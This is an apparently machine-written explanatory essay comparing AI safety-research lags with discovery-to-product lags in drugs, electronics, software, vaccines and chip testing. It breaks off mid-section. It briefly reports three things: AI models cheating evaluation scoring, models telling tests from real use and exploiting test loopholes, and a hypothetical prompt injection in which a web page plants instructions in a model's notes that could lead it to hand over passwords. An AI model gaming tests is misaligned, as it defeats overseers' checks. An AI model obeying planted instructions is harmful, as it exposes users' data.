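# The time from AI discovery to deployment, and whether safety research can keep pace

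## What does it mean for safety research to lag behind capabilities?

Capability research enables artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Safety research covers alignment, which means making systems behave as intended, and evaluation, which means finding out what systems can and will do. The two kinds of research overlap, since a training method that gets a model to follow instructions more closely makes it both safer and more useful. Safety research lags behind when people start using a new capability before anyone has found its problems, tested for them or built a safeguard.

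An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts over weeks or months of training. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and a tester who receives an early checkpoint may be testing something noticeably different from the final product. Once a model works well enough, the developer's own staff can start using it, for instance to write code. This is called internal deployment, and it often begins before the public has access. Release is when the developer makes the model available to customers or the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

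Developers evaluate their own models, and some also let outside organisations test them. One of these organisations is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with a developer and the other three, on models from the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen families, without company involvement.

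### Four delays

People use "the lag" in AI safety to mean at least four different delays, though they often speak of it as one. For a single model, the longest delay can be fifty times the shortest.

In a hypothetical example, university researchers publish a method on 6 March 2030 that lets a model keep written notes during a long job. A company releases a model called Alder 1 without the method on 6 December 2030, but trains its successor, Alder 2, with it. The company's staff start using a checkpoint of Alder 2 on 6 February 2031, and an outside evaluator gets access on 27 February. The company releases Alder 2 on 6 March, making it the first product with note-taking. On 6 June, another research group reports that a malicious web page can plant false instructions in the model's notes, and publishes a filter that blocks the attack. The company adds the filter to Alder 2 on 6 December 2031.

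| Delay | Starts | Ends | Length (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery-to-deployment lag | Researchers publish the note-taking method, 6 March 2030 | Company releases Alder 2, 6 March 2031 | 12 months |
| Time from one release to the next | Company releases Alder 1, 6 December 2030 | Company releases Alder 2, 6 March 2031 | 3 months |
| Testing window | Evaluator gets access, 27 February 2031 | Company releases Alder 2, 6 March 2031 | 1 week |
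| Time from a safety finding to its use | Researchers publish the flaw and the filter, 6 June 2031 | Company adds the filter, 6 December 2031 | 6 months |

The safety lag is the time between a capability coming into use and the arrival of a safety finding, test or safeguard that addresses it. For Alder 2, the lag from release is three months to the published finding and nine months to the working filter. Counting from internal deployment adds a month to each.

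People who mix these up can disagree even when both sides are right. One person could fairly say that safety researchers had a year to think about note-taking before any product used it, while another could fairly say that testers had a week with the actual model. A week is tight for testing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one of METR's standard evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. The thousand or so test runs should finish in about a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check by hand for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

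The time between releases also matters. If the company releases a model every three months, the filter that researchers designed for Alder 2 goes into service on the day Alder 5 comes out, and nobody knows whether it works on the newer model. Three months is realistic, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

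### How far capabilities move during a delay

A nine-month delay is harmless if AI capabilities change little in that time. Measuring the change requires a metric that works across many generations of models. The best known is the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

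METR measures it on a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks it pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, of the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted to that model. The time horizon is the t at which p(t) equals one half, so log t = a/b. The average hides a good deal of variety. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

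METR (2026) reports that, in its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace has since picked up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks.

The growth during a delay follows directly. If the frontier's horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after L months it is H × 2^(L/d). Dividing by H leaves the growth factor:

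2^(L/d)

with L the delay and d the doubling time. Alder 2 itself stands still in this formula. What grows is the frontier around it, including whatever the company trains next.

With a doubling time d of 3.6 months, the one-week testing window gives a factor of 2^(0.23/3.6), or about 1.05. The month of internal deployment before release gives 2^(1/3.6), about 1.2, and the nine months until the filter is in place give 2^(9/3.6), about 5.7. At the older doubling time of seven months, the same nine months would have given about 2.4. To get back to 2.4 at today's pace, the company would have to install the filter in a little over four and a half months. When the doubling time shrinks, a safety lag of the same number of months therefore spans a larger increase in capability.

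A one-week testing window is a problem because of the work that testers cannot fit into a week. Frontier growth during that week is not the reason, since a factor of 1.05 is a 5% change in time horizon, which is far too small for METR to detect.

The formula needs only the doubling time, which is less uncertain than the horizons themselves. In the task collection METR published in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. An error of 10% in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the nine-month factor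 between about 4.8 and 6.9. The reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

### Why a longer time horizon is not the same as more danger

It would be easy to read 5.7 as "5.7 times as dangerous", and that would be wrong for several reasons.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

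The measure is also narrower than its name suggests. In a January note on its limits, METR (2026) stressed that a time horizon is not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Horizons also vary by field, and those for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

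Models did poorly on one kind of safety research that has no checkable answer, designing AI evaluations. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, for its November update, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, estimates on METR's scale were 33 times longer than OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If this finding holds up, the factor of 5.7 overstates how much more AI can do in an ordinary workplace after nine months, though it may still be right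 for well-defined software tasks.

Danger depends on things that a time horizon doesn't measure, such as what a model tends to do when nobody is checking, who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. A model with a short horizon can also be dangerous, because it may need only seconds to give good advice on a laboratory procedure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, put the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete at about half an hour of a programmer's time. Yet several companies had already added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

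So the growth factor is best read as a measure of how outdated a safety result may be. If the horizon of frontier models has grown 5.7-fold since researchers studied a model, they have reason to check whether their findings still apply. They have to find out separately whether the newer models are more dangerous.

### Older ideas behind the worry

The fear that control will come too late is older than modern AI. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, of the University of Aston's Technology Policy Unit, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet tell what its effects will be. By the time they can, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the invented case, the company could easily have redesigned note-taking in the middle of 2030, when no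 product relied on it, but nobody knew of a reason to. A year later, its customers have built their own software around the notes.

Fast adoption shortens the period when a technology is easy to change. Bengio and colleagues found that people adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems weekly by early 2026.

Legal scholars describe a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Legislatures take years to draft and pass a statute, and courts settle disputes one at a time, so a rule can end up describing products that companies no longer sell. The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma often appear together, but they call for different remedies. Faster lawmaking, faster testing or slower development would help if the problem is speed. But if nobody can know a technology's effects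 before people use it, faster testing would help little, and it would make more sense to release the technology gradually and keep it easy to change.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but if they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work. For example, a government might make a particular safety test compulsory and later learn that the test missed the main risk. It would then have given the public false assurance and companies a reason to optimise for the wrong thing.

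More testing before release does not fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer could test for twice as long and still miss a dangerous capability. The review's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to put effective safeguards in place "a critical challenge" in a press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

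### The case that some delay is normal

One reasonable starting view is that a safety lag is normal, because safety research needs something to study. Nobody could have demonstrated the flaw in Alder 2's notes before some model kept notes, and the researchers who found it may well have needed to see what real customers put into them. People use general-purpose products in ways the makers never thought of, and a laboratory can reproduce only some of those uses. On this view, there would be no lag only if researchers had been extraordinarily lucky in their guesses or nobody was releasing anything new.

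METR's time horizon offers some evidence that real use reveals things benchmarks miss. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, because METR needs to run them a thousand at a time. Records of ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google showed how much shorter the horizon can be on messier jobs. In that case real use showed models to be less capable than the benchmark suggested, but it could as easily reveal an unexpected danger. There is also evidence that safety concerns slow deployment, because some customers are waiting for answers before they adopt AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, cites business polling and research in which safety and risk have become a leading bottleneck to adoption.

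I think the view is right about a large class of problems, but it justifies less than it may seem to. The OpenAI and Google figures came from the companies' own staff, so learning from use does not always require a public release, although internal deployment has its own risks. Learning from use also works only if people can repair the harm done while they learn. A customer can rewrite a report spoiled by a planted instruction, but if the instruction leads the model to hand over the customer's passwords, the filter that arrives nine months later is too late to help that customer.

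## How long did discoveries in drugs, electronics and software take to become products?

In the Alder example, a year passed between the first paper on note-taking and the first product that used it. Whether that is short depends on how long other industries took. Published averages for the discovery-to-deployment lag and similar lags range from 7 to 44 years, mostly because researchers measure between different events. A definition that adds ten years to the lag also makes it look as if safety researchers have ten more years of warning.

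### From the last finding to the first sale

In *Academic research and industrial innovation*, Edwin Mansfield (1991) asked research executives at 76 large American firms in seven manufacturing industries about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives reported that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been delayed by at least a year, or not developed at all, without academic findings from the preceding 15 years. For these products and processes, the firms dated the academic finding and the first commercial introduction, and the mean gap was 7.0 years, with a standard error of about 0.6.

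Instrument makers were quickest, at 4.2 years, followed by electrical equipment at 5.3, chemicals at 6.8, information processing at 7.0, drugs at 8.8 and metals at 9.8. Too few oil firms could supply reliable dates. Mansfield also asked about innovations that recent academic work had helped very substantially but that did not strictly need it. Their mean was slightly lower, at 6.4 years.

Two of Mansfield's choices make the lag shorter. If a product needed several findings, he counted from the year of the last one, so the lag for a drug that depended on discoveries from 1965 and 1976 would start in 1976. He also ignored any finding more than 15 years older than the product. Suppose ten products had lags of 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 20 and 25 years. Their mean lag would be 12.5 years, but a 15-year limit would exclude the last three and reduce the mean to 9. Some observers, particularly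 in the drug industry, had told Mansfield that 15 years was too short, but he kept the limit because he wanted a conservative estimate of what academic research was worth.

An older study gives some reason to think the limit had little effect on Mansfield's result. He compared it with Gellman's data on innovations from 1953 to 1973, in which those that came out of academic research had an average lag of 7.2 years and lags could exceed 15 years. But Gellman counted inventions conceived at universities, while Mansfield also counted theories and instruments that companies then built on. Inventions are usually closer to products than theories are, which would lower Gellman's average, while the lack of a limit would raise it. These two effects may have cancelled out.

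Mansfield's restriction to large firms probably had the opposite effect, making the measured lag longer. In his data, each additional $1 billion of annual sales was associated with about 0.38 years of extra lag, so a company with $10 billion more in sales took almost four years longer. His survey excluded companies with fewer than 100 employees, which in Gellman's data had carried out almost 60% of the innovations from academic research, compared with about 20% of other innovations.

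### Drugs, and where to start the clock

Mansfield's 8.8 years is the lowest of several figures for drugs. The highest comes from *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017), which measures from when a whole field of research began to grow rapidly.

They chose 16 fields behind modern cancer treatment. One was monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. For each field they counted the papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of the running total:

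Y = L / (1 + e^−(mx + b))

Here x is the year, Y is the logarithm of the number of papers published by then, L is the level at which Y would flatten out, and m and b are constants fitted to each field. The curve fit 13 of the 16 fields. McNamee and Ledley date a field's initiation to the year the curve bends upwards most sharply, and they consider the field established in the year the curve bends back towards the horizontal most sharply.

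On any curve of this shape, those two points fall at about 21% and 79% of L. Because Y is a logarithm, initiation comes very early. In a field that will eventually produce 100,000 papers, initiation comes at about the 11th paper, and the field counts as established at about the 8,800th.

The study covered 138 cancer drugs. Of these, 73 were either biological products, such as antibodies, or compounds designed to act on a known target in the body. Regulators approved these 73 on average 44 years after their field's initiation and 14 years after it was established, and approved only 10 of them before it was established. Researchers found the other 65 drugs by screening, which means testing compounds to see which ones work and does not require understanding the biology first. Regulators approved 44 of those before their field was established.

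The 44 years is an average over all approved drugs, including later ones in the same field, not the wait for a field's first drug. If a field yields drugs 20, 30 and 40 years after its initiation, the average is 30 years, even though patients had the first drug after 20.

Counting from the particular discovery that made a drug possible gives an answer in between. Cockburn and Henderson, cited by McNamee and Ledley, studied 21 high-impact drugs and found 19 years between publication of the enabling discovery and the first US approval. Toole counted from government funding of the basic research and got 17 to 24 years. The estimates of 9, 19 and 44 years cover roughly the same process and differ mainly because they start from different events.

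Testing in patients takes a fairly fixed part of this time. For cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006, McNamee and Ledley quote an average of 6.2 years in clinical trials, or 7 years with regulatory review. They put the same drugs' total time from initiation to approval at 41 years. Halving the time spent on trials and review would have saved 3.5 years, about as much as cutting the preceding 34 years of research by 10%.

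Testing accounts for a larger share of the time in the shorter estimates. Seven years of trials and review is over a third of Cockburn and Henderson's 19 years. If the drugs in Mansfield's survey spent a similar time in trials and review, the last academic finding they needed came less than two years before the trials began.

### Electronics, and where to stop it

The silicon solar cell shows how the time from discovery to product depends on the end point chosen. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) gives the dates. In the late 1870s, researchers established that light falling on selenium produces an electric current. Bell Laboratories built a working silicon cell in 1954, and the following year it used the design in an outdoor panel that powered telephone lines in Georgia. Solar panels that feed the public grid entered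 the German market in 1991, and in 2009 Germany's solar capacity reached a fifth of the highest level in the paper's data.

Solar cells took 1 year to go from the laboratory cell of 1954 to their first practical use, 37 years to reach the grid market and 55 years to reach wide use. Wide use came about 130 years after the selenium cell. The 1991 date for the grid market is open to dispute. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, reproduces International Energy Agency figures that put solar's entry into the German market in 1983.

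Gross and colleagues worked out the same dates for 13 innovations. They dated invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype. They counted a product as widely used once the number in use reached 20% of its peak, or of the latest figure if the number was still growing. The table shows their dates for electrical and electronic products.

| Product (market) | Invented | First sold | Widely used | Years to first sale | Years to wide use |
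|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 44 |
| Solar panels on the grid (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 55 |
| Video cassette recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 27 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 29 |
| Rechargeable lithium-ion battery (global) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 27 |
| LCD television (global) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 20 |

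Across all 13 innovations, the median time from invention was 18 years to first sale and 32 years to wide use, so measuring only to first sale gives a little over half the lag. Products that replaced something familiar took a median of 27 years to reach wide use, compared with 35.5 for products that had to create a market. LCD televisions, for example, could rely on the place in the living room, the broadcasting system and the retail trade that cathode-ray sets had already established.

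The car was the slowest of the 13, at 69 years, which surprised Gross and colleagues. They count from an 1885 vehicle to 1954, when American households had 53 million vehicles, a fifth of the 258 million they had in 2014. Cars were common in the United States well before 1954, but rising incomes and a growing population kept increasing the eventual total, which moved the 20% mark to a later year. If Americans one day own 300 million vehicles, the same rule will give the car a longer lag, although its early history will be the same.

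Some sources also cite a mean of 39 years from the same project. The UK Energy Research Centre's project page, *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies*, describes the original working paper as a draft and links to the later article by Gross and colleagues. According to Gopalakrishnan's 2017 newspaper column, *It takes long from invention to commercialization*, the draft covered 14 innovations and gave means of 29 years for replacement products and 42 years for products aimed at new markets.

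The draft also used different end points. In *Innovation in energy*, a slide presentation of the earlier work, Gross treated a power technology as widely used once it supplied 20% of a country's electricity, and the median for such technologies was 50 years. The published rule used 20% of the technology's own peak capacity instead, which gave a median of 43 years. The mean of the 13 published durations is about 36 years, higher than the median of 32 because of a few very slow cases such as the car.

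### Software

Lags in software were not much shorter, according to a classic study by Redwine and Riddle (1985), even though software needs no factory and seldom needs a regulator's approval. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) describes how they traced technologies that had begun mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. These included the Unix operating system, methods for building compilers (the programs that turn human-written code into machine instructions) and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification).

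"Software Technology Maturation" (1985) divided the history of each software technology it studied into six phases, from basic research to popularisation. The technologies took an average of 17 years, with a range of 11 to 23, to get from a formulated concept to the point where popularisation could begin. Once developed, a technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available.

Accounts of the study differ on where the 17 years end. In *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, Locklear (2019) defines the process as running from conception to widespread use. Pfleeger ends it when a technology is ready to spread, before two stages of popularisation, at 40% and 70% of the software community. If Pfleeger is right, widespread use took longer than 17 years.

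Pfleeger also criticises Redwine and Riddle for defining technology loosely, since they group a product like Unix with military standards and something as broad as "software engineering principles". It is hard to say what year a principle was first formulated. The slow pace is still believable, because most of these technologies were ways of working. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but a company adopting a new method must retrain its programmers. Pfleeger reports that a study of technology transfer at NASA found most software professionals resistant to change.

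More recent evidence comes from patents, which have to list earlier work that bears on the invention. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) matched about 70,000 citations in US patents to papers from the four leading conferences on human-computer interaction, the study of how people operate computers. The cited papers were 10.5 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8 years. Their median age rose from around 5 years for papers cited in 1989 to between 10 and 15 years, depending on the conference, for those cited in 2014.

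Part of that growth comes from the sample starting with papers from 1980. A patent from 1989 could not cite a paper more than nine years old, while a patent from 2014 could cite one 34 years old. But the newest paper each patent cited also got older, from under 5 years in 1989 to around 10 in 2011. By then the conferences were publishing many more papers a year, which should have made it easier to find a recent one to cite, so at least some of the slowdown was probably real.

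A citation in a patent can also come later than the product. Cao and colleagues give the example of a US patent on touch interfaces, granted to Apple in August 2012, that cites a 1985 conference paper on a multi-touch tablet. The gap is 27 years, but Apple had been selling phones with multi-touch screens since 2007. Cao and colleagues also describe their end point as the date the patent was issued in one place and the date it was filed in another, and those dates can be years apart.

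### The discoveries that went nowhere

All of these studies start with successful technologies and look backwards. Mansfield asked about products that firms had brought to market, and McNamee and Ledley studied drugs that regulators had approved. Gross and colleagues chose widely used technologies because good data existed for them, and say they did not consider failures. Redwine and Riddle traced technologies that were already well known. The average lags therefore leave out technologies that failed, such as the automated design tools Pfleeger mentions, which companies bought for their programmers and which later disappeared from the market.

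An average lag that leaves out failures shows only how long the successes took. Cao and colleagues found that patents had cited 20.1% of the papers from the four conferences, a high rate for science. The average of 10.5 years covers only those papers. The rest have no lag to measure, and many of them will never be cited by a patent.

The lag gives safety researchers less warning than its length suggests, because they don't know which of this year's papers will end up in products. Even if an idea took ten years to reach a successful product, for most of that time it was one among thousands, and nobody had a particular reason to pick it out.

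Samples that include only successes also make recent discoveries look fast. Suppose half of all useful findings take 5 years to reach a product and half take 20. Someone who looks in 2026 at findings from 2016 will see only those that took 5 years, and may conclude that slow findings no longer occur. Mansfield's 15-year limit also leaves out long lags, but it applies equally to early and late products. A cut-off at the present day shortens the measured lags only for recent discoveries, so it can create a false trend.

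The closest comparison for an AI lag that ends at release is the time from a published finding to the first sale. That was about 7 years in Mansfield's survey, and nearer 20 for drugs when researchers counted from the enabling discovery. Comparing such an AI lag with the 32 years to wide use, or the 44 years from the birth of a research field, would make AI look much more exceptional than it is.

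### Did the lags get shorter?

Over the twentieth century, competitors began to enter the market much sooner after a new product went on sale. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time from commercial introduction to the start of competitive entry for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. These figures measure how fast rivals could imitate a product, but not how long the first company took to develop it.

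New technologies also began to spread between countries faster. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) studied 31 technologies in 139 countries for *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a background paper for WIPO's report. They found that the lag before a country adopted a new technology fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall comes from the method. A technology invented after 2000 cannot yet have a lag of more than about 25 years, and WIPO's charts count 3G and 4G as separate technologies, though each upgraded existing mobile networks. But the method is unlikely to explain all of the fall. The telegraph and the car took around four decades to reach countries around the world, while generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release because people could use it over the existing internet.

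WIPO's patent data show a similar trend. Over the past 50 years, the average time before an inventor in another country first cites a patented invention has halved. In 1988 foreign citations took 12% longer to appear than domestic ones, but by 2020 the difference had essentially disappeared. WIPO counts only citations within five years of the original filing and excludes uncited inventions, so slow cases are missing throughout the period.

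Another weakness of the measure is that a first citation is the earliest of many possible ones, so it tends to arrive sooner when more people file patents, even if no individual inventor has become quicker at picking up ideas. Online databases with automatic translation probably also shortened the time to first citation. WIPO found, however, that citations of biopharmaceutical inventions went from 10% faster than average in the early 2000s to as much as 25% slower after the trend reversed in the early 2010s.

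There is much less sign of a speed-up between the original discovery and the first product. WIPO reports that scientific articles are still first cited in a patent after 10 years on average, and in human-computer interaction the delay grew. Gellman's figure of 7.2 years for 1953 to 1973 is nearly the same as Mansfield's 7.0 for 1975 to 1985, though the comparison may not mean much. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years from discovery to regulatory approval, according to WIPO, partly because breeders have to adapt them to local soil, climate and pests. The more recent products in Gross and colleagues' sample seem to have arrived faster, but they caution that 13 cases are too few to confirm a trend, and the 20% rule makes products whose sales are still growing look faster than they were.

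If this reading is right, the time from discovery to first sale shortened only a little in the older industries, while the time from first sale to the arrival of competitors shortened much more. A company that introduced a new product in 1900 could expect to be the only seller for decades, so if a fault came to light in the tenth year, only that company had to correct it. For a product introduced in the 1970s, several competitors would have been selling their own versions by the tenth year.

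## What happened to safety testing when those industries sped up?

Drug regulators, vaccine developers, chip makers and software companies have tried to bring products to market faster by shortening safety tests, running them alongside other work, or leaving some until after the sale. The results varied a good deal, and how much time they saved explains little of the difference.

### Drugs approved close to a deadline

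Drug companies test a new drug in a fixed order. After laboratory and animal studies, researchers give it to a few dozen people to look for obvious harm and find a dose (phase 1). Next they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2), and then to hundreds or thousands in trials that compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment (phase 3). The company sends the results to a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA). After approving a drug, the FDA keeps collecting reports of side effects and can add warnings or push for a withdrawal.

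Monitoring after approval matters because the trials are fairly small and short. According to Fortune (2017), most follow fewer than 1,000 patients for six months or less. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that a trial of 1,000 patients will include no case. If the side effect takes a year to develop, a six-month trial will miss it however many patients take part.

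Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed, for a median of 11.7 years, all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to their abstract, which katheride reprints on the library blog *Hot Topics*, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one safety event after approval. An event meant a withdrawal over safety, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or an FDA safety communication. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals. For the affected drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, so a safety lag of several years is common even in an industry known for its caution.

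The FDA had no time limits on its reviews until 1992, when Congress responded to complaints from patients and drug companies. Companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to finish 90% of reviews within six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later 10, for the rest. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals then piled up just before the deadlines. A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one in its fourth month. By the eighth month the rate had fallen about twelvefold.

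An earlier study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs approved at the last minute had more safety problems later. After the FDA found mistakes in the study, Carpenter issued corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received a boxed warning or left the market over safety, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

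Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others, so a few disputed cases matter. If four of the 13 did not count, the rate would fall to about 10%, twice the comparison rate instead of three times. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed many in its own records.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and accounted for the disease each one treated, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For a drug approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problems arise at the end of a review, when FDA staff settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing risks. They may cut those discussions short because the deadline is close.

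Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disagreed in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious confounding factors that the analysis left out. After they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 paper.

Downing and colleagues' data give some support to each side. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as those with longer reviews, perhaps because the FDA can approve a drug quickly when the evidence is clear. Difficult cases may take until the deadline, and those drugs might have had more safety events whenever the FDA approved them. The association between deadlines and safety events looks real,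 but nobody has shown that the deadlines caused the additional events.

The FDA also speeds up some drugs by asking for less evidence. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. In Downing and colleagues' data, drugs approved this way had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020 (69%) had later safety actions, the first after a median of 2.2 years.

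The 69% is not directly comparable with Downing's 32% because it includes ordinary additions to the list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%. Mooghali and colleagues also found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. A likely reason is that requiring safety analyses uncovers more problems.

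### What developers skipped for the Covid-19 vaccines, and what they kept

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. The developers could draw on years of work on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, and they also rearranged the usual steps.

| Step | Change | What happened |
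|---|---|---|
| Trial phases | Run in parallel | A single trial plan covered all three phases, and the large final stage began on 27 July 2020 |
| Manufacturing | Run in parallel | Companies made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked |
| Follow-up before authorisation | Shortened | The FDA asked for a median of at least two months after the last dose |
| FDA review | Shortened | Three weeks, from 20 November to 11 December |
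| Randomised trial against a placebo | Kept | About 43,500 people took part |
| Outside scrutiny | Kept | An independent board watched the trial data, and FDA advisers debated the results in public |

Early manufacturing put money at risk but not patients, because the companies would have thrown the doses away if the vaccine had failed. The shorter follow-up did involve a safety risk, which the FDA accepted because vaccine side effects usually appear within about six weeks and people were dying of Covid-19. The FDA granted full approval in August 2021, based on longer follow-up.

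The epidemic itself also made the trial faster. The plan called for a final analysis once 164 participants had caught Covid-19, so the length of the trial depended on how quickly people became infected:

time needed = cases needed / (participants × infection rate)

If 0.4% of a placebo group of 20,000 people were infected each month, researchers would see 80 cases a month, or 160 after two months. At a tenth of that infection rate, they would need 20 months to see 160 cases. In the actual trial, there were 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group, which gives an efficacy of 95%.

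Monitoring later found harms that the trial had been too small to reveal. One was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that mostly affected young men after the second dose. By June 2021, US authorities had received about 41 reports for every million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29. At that rate, even if all of the roughly 21,700 people vaccinated in Pfizer's trial had been young men, researchers would have expected only 0.9 cases. The FDA added a warning that June, half a year after authorising the vaccine.

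Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which used a different technology, caused a rare and sometimes fatal clotting disorder. US authorities paused its use on 13 April 2021, about six weeks after authorisation, when they knew of six cases among nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine to people who could not or would not take a different one.

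Six weeks is far shorter than the median of 4.2 years for drugs. It was possible because doctors had given millions of doses within weeks and health authorities were watching closely for this kind of problem. But the same rapid rollout exposed millions of people before anyone knew about the problem. A rapid rollout also shortens the wait only for rare side effects, because researchers still need five years to find one that takes five years to develop.

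### How chip makers test nine years in six weeks

Buyers may expect a computer chip to work for ten years, but its maker cannot test it for ten years before selling it. Engineers instead use accelerated life testing, in which they run chips under harsher conditions than customers will and calculate how much ordinary use the test represents.

Heat is the usual choice, because many of the processes that wear out a chip are chemical or physical reactions that go faster when it is hot. The Arrhenius equation gives their rate:

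rate = A × e^(−E/kT)

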